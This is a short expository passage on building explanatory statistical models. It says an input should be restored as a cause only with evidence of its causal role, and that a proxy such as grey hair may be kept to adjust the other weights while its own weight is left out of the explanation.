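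In a model meant to explain, an input should be restored as a cause only if there is evidence of its causal role, such as a trial in which changing the input changed the target, or records showing that the input came first and that the builder had the direction wrong. Better accuracy is not evidence of this. An input like grey hair can also be restored to correct the weights of the true causes, but its own weight should be left out of the explanation.
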